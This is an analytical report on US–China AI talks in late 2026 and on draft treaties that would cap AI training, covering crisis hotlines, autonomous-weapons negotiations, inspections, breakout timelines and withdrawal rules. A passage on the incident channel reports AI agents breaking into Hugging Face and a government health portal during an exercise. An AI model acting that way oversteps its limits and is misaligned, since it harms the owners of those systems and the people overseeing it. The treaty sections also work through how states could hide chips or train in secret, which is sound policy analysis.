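Before the summit, Bessent said he hoped to use the talks around it to set up the warning channel and compare methods of testing AI models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. By early December, no account of such a meeting had come to light. The governments may have met quietly, postponed the meeting, or treated their contacts in Shenzhen as the November round.

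The trade truce continued. On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting critical minerals by two months, to 27 January 2027. The earlier suspension had been for a year. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), says the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce on 10 January. China can therefore reimpose the ban soon if the wider talks fail. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Beijing called for dialogue and reserved the right to respond.

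The two governments also describe the truce differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says China promised to "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. China only suspended some of them, and it still requires export licences and bans sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). By early December, Washington was accusing Beijing of failing to make rare earths easier to buy, Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

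The two sides still disagree about what China promised on gallium, even though officials can count shipments of it. They would have even more room to disagree over phrases such as "human control" in an AI agreement.

### Earlier breaks in military contact

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. China has often refused to talk when relations were bad. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room the few times the Americans used it.

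| Date | Dispute | What happened to communication |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan | Chinese officials left American calls unanswered for hours |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | China cancelled three sets of military talks |
| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China refused a call between the defence ministers |
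| July 2024 | The United States sold arms to Taiwan | China suspended talks on arms control |
| November 2026 | The United States tightened its chip controls | Military talks continued |

China stayed silent in these cases to show its anger, not because the equipment failed. Some Chinese officials have also argued that crisis channels encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. In 2001, Chinese officials may also have needed time to find out what had happened and agree on what they could say.

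Contact between the United States and China has been steadier in 2026. In September the two governments promised to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Naval and air officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, just after the new chip rules, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

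### Why the chip dispute did not stop the talks

The events of November could be read as a sign that the two governments have learned to keep their disputes separate. The chip rules directly targeted China's AI industry and came days before a summit. China had broken off talks in 2022 and 2024 over Taiwan, but this time Xi received Trump warmly, the two militaries kept meeting, and the minerals ban stayed suspended. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding on human involvement.

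Another reading is that the AI talks survived because they bound neither country. Neither had stopped a training run or admitted an inspector, so neither could punish the other by withdrawing such a concession. Washington would have lost little by cancelling the talks, while China would have lost a chance to argue against the controls. In the NDTV report, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero calls Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls. If she is right, China kept talking because it hoped to change American chip policy, not because it regarded AI safety as a separate matter.

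China had already publicly linked AI cooperation to export controls. Four days before the new rules, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. China has not publicly made the AI talks conditional on lifting the controls, but it could easily do so.

The survival of the talks is only weak evidence that the two governments would keep a burdensome AI limit through a dispute like this one. Suppose an observer initially put the chance of that at 50%. Governments that would keep the limit might continue talking 95% of the time, but those that wouldn't might still do so 85% of the time, because talking requires little of them. On these rough figures, the continued talks should raise the observer's estimate only to 53%.

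The trade truce between the United States and China is better evidence of how dependable the two governments are, because each gives something up to maintain it. If a more dependable pair of governments would have extended the truce 80% of the time and a less dependable pair 40%, the extension should raise the estimated probability that this is the more dependable pair from 50% to 67%. But keeping the truce is less risky than keeping an agreement to stop training large AI models. If the United States broke the trade deal, China could restore its minerals ban within weeks, while a government that had stopped training large models could not catch up so quickly.

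The November case also didn't involve the kind of dispute that has done the most damage before. Talks broke off in 2022 and 2024 over Taiwan, where China thinks its sovereignty is at stake. Talks continued during a dispute over chips, but that doesn't show they would continue during a blockade of the island.

Chip controls would also be hard to keep out of an agreement with real limits. If the United States and China accepted the same compute ceiling while the United States kept its chip controls, China would be restricted by both and the United States only by the ceiling. China would probably ask for chips in return for accepting the ceiling, much as the laggard receives technology in Stafford and Trager's model. Trump has said he wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

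Support for restraint may also depend heavily on the two presidents. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, also quoted by NDTV, expects Democrats in the Congress that meets in January to press for stricter chip controls. The leaders' friendship will then provide less protection for the working groups on AI and trade.

### What an incident channel could do

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a more encouraging precedent than the Chinese ones. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to help the ship. Without the message, the Soviet Union might have thought the United States was entering the war.

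An AI channel could serve a similar purpose if a system did something its government had not ordered. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents, AI programs that act with little supervision, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an exercise with OpenAI models. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that governments focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

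If this happened in China and investigators traced the software to an American company, Chinese officials might initially think an accident and a deliberate attack were equally likely. If they expected the American government to use the channel to report 80% of real accidents and to disguise 20% of deliberate attacks as accidents, a call reporting an accident would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 20%. If they expected it to disguise 70% of attacks, the same call would lower their estimate only to 47%.

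The absence of a call would also be evidence. In the more trusting case, it should lead Chinese officials to raise their estimate of the probability of an attack to 80%. That could be a dangerous mistake if the American government didn't know about the accident. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July but says the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, no government could have warned anyone unless it had found out before the company did.

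Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks the United States and China each first need a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and employ technical staff to handle the warnings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says neither government has explained who would staff the warning channel or what should happen after an alert.

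A caller could make a warning more believable by including facts that the other side could check, such as the addresses the agent was using and instructions for blocking it. But those details might reveal weaknesses in the caller's own systems, which is an example of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. Triolo says the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

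If an AI agreement existed, officials could use the channel to ask about suspicious activity before deciding how to respond. They would still need another way to check the answers, because a state secretly training a forbidden model would have a strong reason to deny it.

### Declarations on military AI

Agreements among many states have not made up for the lack of firm commitments between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The main meetings on military AI are the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including both, endorsed a general call for responsible use. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China declined.

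At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The declaration was not binding, but some governments were uncomfortable that it was more concrete than the earlier ones. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma over whether to limit themselves while their rivals went ahead. China's refusal in 2024 came before the American one, so a single government's change of policy does not explain why support declined.

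In other cases a change of government did matter. The United States and China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. By the Paris summit of February 2025, Trump had replaced Biden, and the United States refused to sign a statement that China accepted. These declarations impose no duties, so a new government can abandon one without giving notice or breaking any law.

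Binding rules on AI exist outside the military field. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, but its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so one state can block an agreement that all the others support.

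Few states vote against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, but support among the leading military powers has weakened. In December 2023, 152 states voted for a resolution expressing concern about these weapons and four voted against. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. In December 2025, a resolution on the subject passed by 164 votes to six, with the United States joining Russia in opposing it.

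Russia, India, Israel and the United States have resisted a binding treaty during the Geneva talks. They give different reasons, including that existing laws of war are sufficient and that states don't yet understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Supporters of a treaty reply that the technology is spreading faster than the talks are moving. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft text was ready to serve as a basis for negotiation.

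The treaty's Seventh Review Conference took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the same week as the Shenzhen summit. It extended the talks by two years but left open whether any result would be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so governments that oppose a binding treaty can keep working on the text without agreeing to one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

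Even governments that support human control may mean very different things by it. In 2022, China told the Geneva talks that an autonomous weapon is "unacceptable" if, among other things, no human can stop it once it has started and it can expand its own abilities through learning. Few armies would want such a weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every target. Both governments could therefore endorse human control in Shenzhen without changing any weapon they were building.

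States that want stronger rules could negotiate in another forum, where a single objection could not stop them. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s after consensus talks under the same convention had produced only weaker limits. They got their treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and China did not join, and the restraint of those three states would matter at least as much with autonomous weapons.

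## Draft AI agreements and their provisions for crises

Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit AI development, but no dispute has tested them. Readers can still check which failures the drafters expected and whether the clauses would work together in a crisis.

The most detailed draft comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The agreement, led jointly by the United States and China, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues, who published the draft in November 2025, describe its numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

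| What could go wrong | The clause meant to contain it |
|---|---|
| A state trains a dangerous system | No training runs above 10²⁴ operations; American and Chinese inspectors must approve runs above 10²² (Article IV) |
| A state hides chips | Governments move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared, inspected sites within 120 days (Article V) |
| A state stockpiles chips and then leaves | The governing council may cap yearly chip production (Article VI) |
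| Inspectors can no longer tell what chips are doing | The owner must switch the chips off (Article VII) |
| Better algorithms make the ceiling useless | A ban on research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine inspections (Articles VIII and IX) |
| One party suspects another | An explanation within five days, then possibly an inspection (Articles X and XI) |
| Someone tries to build superintelligence anyway | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force (Article XII) |
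| A party wants to leave | Twelve months' notice, during which it gives up its chips (Article XV) |

### How long the ceiling would delay a breakout

By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed ceiling. They had published many of these, and no government could take the published models back. The draft therefore sets a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models.

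It exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters and to runs 100 and 1,000 times the ceiling.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
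|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 117 days |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the ceiling in 12 days, though a training run 100 times larger would take it years. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 1% of the lower figure would be enough to build such a cluster.

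In a crisis, declared data centres could be more dangerous than hidden ones. The draft lets their owners keep running existing models, so the chips stay in place. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips, it could exceed the ceiling the same day and finish a training run 100 times that size in under two weeks. Inspectors could make this harder by insisting on slow connections between the chips, since the government would then have to rewire the site first.

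Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If states dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. Their proposal lets states keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and because they are optimistic that strong inspections and governments willing to enforce the rules would stop a breakout. A serious dispute between the United States and China could end both the inspections and the willingness to enforce the rules at once.

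The ceiling also depends on the research ban, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, yielded roughly two years' worth of progress at once.

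The draft would forbid parties to carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track many of them. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. This makes the research ban the weakest part of the draft, because a government can hide a few researchers much more easily than a data centre.

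### A quarrel between the two leading powers

The United States and China would be the first members of the draft's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either could block a decision. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the training ceiling immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues model challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. The convention requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection, but the draft requires every council member's agreement to start one. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of its own territory.

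*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have a 15-member council approve inspections by majority vote. No single member could veto an inspection, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries vote inspectors into its military sites. The MIRI draft relies more on the two countries' own intelligence services and on their inspectors at declared sites.

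The drafts also differ on what happens when nobody decides whether to approve a training run. In the MIRI draft, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. During a trade dispute, either government could stop its rival's medium-sized training runs by refusing to sign. In the book's draft, a run may go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days or ask for more time. This rule removes that leverage, but an agency too divided or short-staffed to respond would let dangerous runs through.

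Under the MIRI draft, a state accused of breaking the agreement must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then order more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions, but an accused state that sits on the council can block all of these measures. Any party with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence may use force without asking the council, which reviews the attack only afterwards.

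A split between the United States and China would therefore remove most of the joint steps that governments could take after an unsatisfactory explanation and before an attack. A suspicious government could still impose its own sanctions or go to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto, but it would have no agreed way to establish the facts.

### Force and withdrawal

Article XII of the MIRI draft permits cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Attackers must treat force as a last resort, limit harm to civilians, explain their reasons publicly and say what would make them stop. They may not use an attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions.

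Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that explicit rules make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. But their draft presumes that unauthorized training above the ceiling is an attempt to build superintelligence, which could include training by a company that miscounted its computation. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should protect such a company, but in an emergency the attacker would decide whether that requirement was met.

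The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm, the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025 as precedents, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would say that training a model is not an armed attack.

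Attacks could also end the inspections that the treaty depends on. Under the draft, an attacker must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased. After the 2025 strikes, Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so nobody could confirm that work there had ceased. The attacker may also stop when it decides that the threat is over, but without inspectors it would have little evidence for that judgment.

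The MIRI draft lets a party leave under an extraordinary-events clause. During the 12-month notice period, the party must hand over or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it can still face attack after it leaves. Scher and colleagues found no past treaty that requires so much of a departing state.

Few governments that feared a rival would withdraw lawfully. If China believed that the United States was cheating, leaving lawfully would mean disarming first. China would have more reason to stop the inspections and call this a suspension, as Russia did under New START. The draft has no separate procedure for suspension, although a discontented party would probably try suspension before withdrawal.

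### A coalition without every state

In a separate essay, MIRI argues that a coalition could prevent superintelligence without every country's help if it controlled chips, chip factories and cloud computing. Most AI chips are American designs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of their processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A country outside the coalition would struggle to replace its chips as they wore out.

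Member countries could use the coalition's computing under supervision. Non-members would face trade restrictions, including bans on selling their AI services to members. Members would also forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere, so researchers could not lawfully avoid the rules by moving abroad.

This would work best against a country that had few chips to begin with. Suppose a state stays outside with 50,000 H100s, and half of its remaining chips wear out every three years. Its effective computing power would still hold steady if its algorithms became 26% more efficient each year, far below the recent rate of tripling each year. Isolated researchers might not manage even that, but the state could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days, before many of its chips had worn out. The coalition would have to persuade the state to stop, or use force against it. MIRI accepts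 that countries with very large numbers of chips must join, and it expects pressure from the United States and China to bring them in.

MIRI wants at least as much participation as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has. That might not be enough by its own reasoning, because it thinks a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea did so after announcing that it had left. MIRI also cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a state that leaves, but they did not stop North Korea from building bombs.

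A split inside the coalition would be harder to contain. If China left, the United States and its partners could still deny it the best chip-making machines, although China is developing its own. China could do much less to cut off the United States' supply if the United States left. Chinese negotiators might therefore insist on strengthening China's chip industry before they signed. The draft makes this difficult because every council member must approve a transfer of chip-making equipment after considering the risk that the recipient will withdraw.

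MIRI also acknowledges that members might abandon the agreement if they doubted that anyone could stop an outsider. Those members would still have their declared chips, so they could join the race quickly.

### Finke's five-year agreement

In his July 2026 proposal, Finke is more concerned that the limits might outlast the reasons for them, or that governments might change their minds. He assumes that no country can switch off another's chips and that states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

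His agreement would set a five-year cap on the computation used for training. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

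Finke borrows part of this design from the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to study the problem, and two years later they accepted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI advances much faster, he would impose the limits first and leave the conditions for lifting them until later.

A government might accept restrictions for five years that it would refuse if they were indefinite. But a government that wanted to resume training could obstruct the new organisation and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that the agreement could move to its next phase with only some of the parties' approval. That would help against an obstructive smaller member, but probably not against the United States or China.

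The fixed term also weakens restraint near its end, as the earlier repeated game shows. Suppose detection takes two quarters and a state considers cheating two quarters before the agreement expires. By the time anyone finds out, the agreement is over and the others can punish the state only by refusing to renew it. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the state complies only if it thinks the chance of a lasting renewal is above about 23%. If political tension lowers the discount factor to 0.8, the chance must exceed about 56%. An early decision on renewal would therefore do more to preserve restraint than one in the final months.

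### Whether four months is enough

Finke based his four months' notice on the fastest data-centre construction so far, but he also cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre.

Suppose an outsider takes four months to build a data centre and three months to train a model there, so it finishes in month seven. A member of the agreement detects the construction after one month and immediately gives the required four months' notice. It can start training in month five and, at the same speed, finishes in month eight, one month after the outsider. When the notice period equals the construction time, a member with no other advantage falls behind by as long as it took to detect the construction. It could catch up if it had more chips or better algorithms, which Finke expects members to have.

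If the outsider needed 12 months to build, the same member would finish seven months ahead. If the outsider needed four months and the member had to give 12 months' notice, as in the MIRI draft, the member would finish nine months behind. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to stop the outsider, so they don't expect members to win such a race.

A state that gave notice of withdrawal and secretly began training at once could use 100,000 H100s to finish a run of 10²⁷ operations before the four-month notice period ended. Inspectors would therefore need full access until the last day, when the departing state would have the least reason to cooperate.

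The MIRI draft gives governments about four months to find and declare their chips when the treaty begins. If two governments let an agreement lapse and then regretted it, they might need another four months to restore confidence in their chip counts. Keeping the chip register and the inspectors in place after the limits ended would avoid this delay.

Finke includes the exit clause mainly so that members can respond to a capable state outside the agreement. He would leave it out if no such state remained. He also points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and to disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

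The naval treaty is an imperfect example of a treaty with no exit, because it allowed a party to end it from the end of 1936, and Japan did so on the earliest date allowed. It shows the effect of a long fixed term more than that of having no exit. If a rival cheated on a treaty with no exit clause, the general law of treaties would still let the other members respond to a material breach, but they would have to show that one had occurred. Finke himself warns that a government without a lawful exit is more likely to cheat.

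### Other ways to keep an agreement stable

Negotiators could set out graded responses, so that a late declaration or a disputed reading would not end the agreement. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, suspended Syria's voting rights without expelling it. Graded responses give a state time to correct a mistake and make a false alarm less harmful. However, a state that knows the early penalties will be mild may decide to cheat and accept them. The early steps would also have to take only days, since the table of training times shows how much a state could do in two weeks.

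A standing commission could examine disputed facts before governments made public accusations. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972, and the INF Treaty had another, which failed to settle the dispute over a Russian missile. An AI commission would work better if it had agreed procedures that began automatically, such as an extra inspection whenever a site used much more electricity than its owner had declared. Each government would have to accept some inspections it might otherwise refuse, and could lose military or commercial secrets as a result.

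Governments could try to separate an AI agreement from disputes over trade and territory. The INF Treaty became possible after the Soviet Union stopped tying it to missile defence. Both AI proposals discourage such ties by allowing states to withdraw only after extraordinary events. The MIRI draft adds that these events must relate to the treaty's subject, but New START had a similar clause and Russia suspended its participation anyway. Keeping the issues separate would also prevent negotiators from offering trade benefits in return for limits on AI. The MIRI coalition would depend on such benefits, and on sanctions, to attract and discipline its members.

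Taiwan makes it especially difficult to separate an AI agreement from territorial disputes. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for nuclear material under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. But Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so a Chinese blockade over its territorial claim would also interrupt the monitoring of new chips.

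A more radical idea is to let each side halt the other's computing. Scher and colleagues mention switches inside data centres that could permanently disable the chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. No past arms treaty has given states such direct control over each other's equipment. The ABM Treaty is a distant parallel because it kept both sides vulnerable to retaliation. Another of their options is to keep key equipment in a third country. The 2015 Iran deal is a precedent for this, since Iran sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia.

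If AI chips had working off switches, a state would gain little by breaking the agreement, and its rival could stop it without missiles. But a hacker or a frightened official could shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the same chips. States could also use chip licences as leverage in a tariff dispute, and a government that feared this would want to build unlocked chips secretly. The technology is also not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a state cheating in secret.

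States could also keep their capacity low enough that a breakout would take a long time. The 2015 deal did this by limiting Iran's centrifuges and uranium as well as its level of enrichment. The AI equivalent would limit the number of chips as well as the size of training runs. With 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000, a state would need 117 days instead of 12 to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would give its rivals more time to respond. But the limit would leave far less computing power for permitted uses. Small hidden stocks would also matter more, because 1,000 secret chips are a much larger advantage over a rival with 10,000 than over one with 100,000.

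### The case against an AI treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that limits would bind only the law-abiding. They say American courts would make companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also think China favours AI arms control because it is behind and wants to slow its rival. The National Institute for Public Policy, whose criticism of arms control was discussed earlier, published the article in July.

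The Soviet biological programme supports their warning about secret cheating. Their claim that China intends to cheat on an AI treaty is harder to establish, since they infer it largely from China's trade conduct and political aims. China also declined to endorse the declarations on military AI in Seoul and A Coruña, which suggests that it does not strongly want limits on military AI. Dodge and Hochberg report that Anthropic withdrew two models from public release after a vaguely worded letter from the US Commerce Department in June 2026. They argue from this that rules cannot make models safe, but the case also shows how quickly an American company may comply.

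Dodge and Hochberg's other main objection is that nobody can count AI as inspectors count missiles, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. This is a good argument against limits on use, but the MIRI draft mainly limits chips and training runs. They reply that inspections and ceilings won't work for computing time either. They acknowledge that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument, though they developed the ideas in conversation with it and edited the text.

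They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, cloud computing and expertise, rather than pursue a treaty. But their evidence suggests that denying China these things would also be difficult. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Such evasion would weaken a treaty too, but a treaty would at least add inspectors inside China.

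The stronger version of their argument is that the United States could still race ahead if export controls failed, whereas a treaty that China evaded might stop only the United States. Scher and colleagues answer that their draft does not depend on trust, since each power would have its own inspectors, intelligence services and sources inside the other's programmes. They also think that winning the race would not protect the winner if nobody could control the system it built. This second answer will not convince readers who think loss of control is unlikely.

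In their collection, Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, but for different reasons. Sarah Kreps fears a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer, which implies that a long pause could prolong the danger. Inspections would reduce that uncertainty, but her objection would become much stronger if they stopped while the limits remained. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety.

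Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. It could require separate hardware or digital watermarks, and companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. This would make later limits easier to verify, and governments would have to give up less. But it would not stop anyone from training a more powerful system, and the threat of losing customers might matter little to an army at war.

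### From talks to limits

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign their treaty, so they sketch a gradual path towards it. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year and notify each other before large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test inspections before bringing the full treaty into force. In the last two stages, the parties would use the pause to solve the safety problems and eventually build superintelligence.

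The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. The two governments have not exchanged lists of data centres or promised to announce training runs.

A gradual approach would let the two governments learn whether they could keep small promises through a dispute before they accepted larger ones. But it would also give them time to build secret data centres before inspections began, and the number of chips to find would keep growing. Once the treaty was in force, Scher and colleagues would have governments register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100. These deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to exceed the ceiling. The smallest covered clusters might take until the second year to register, although the treaty allows only 120 days.
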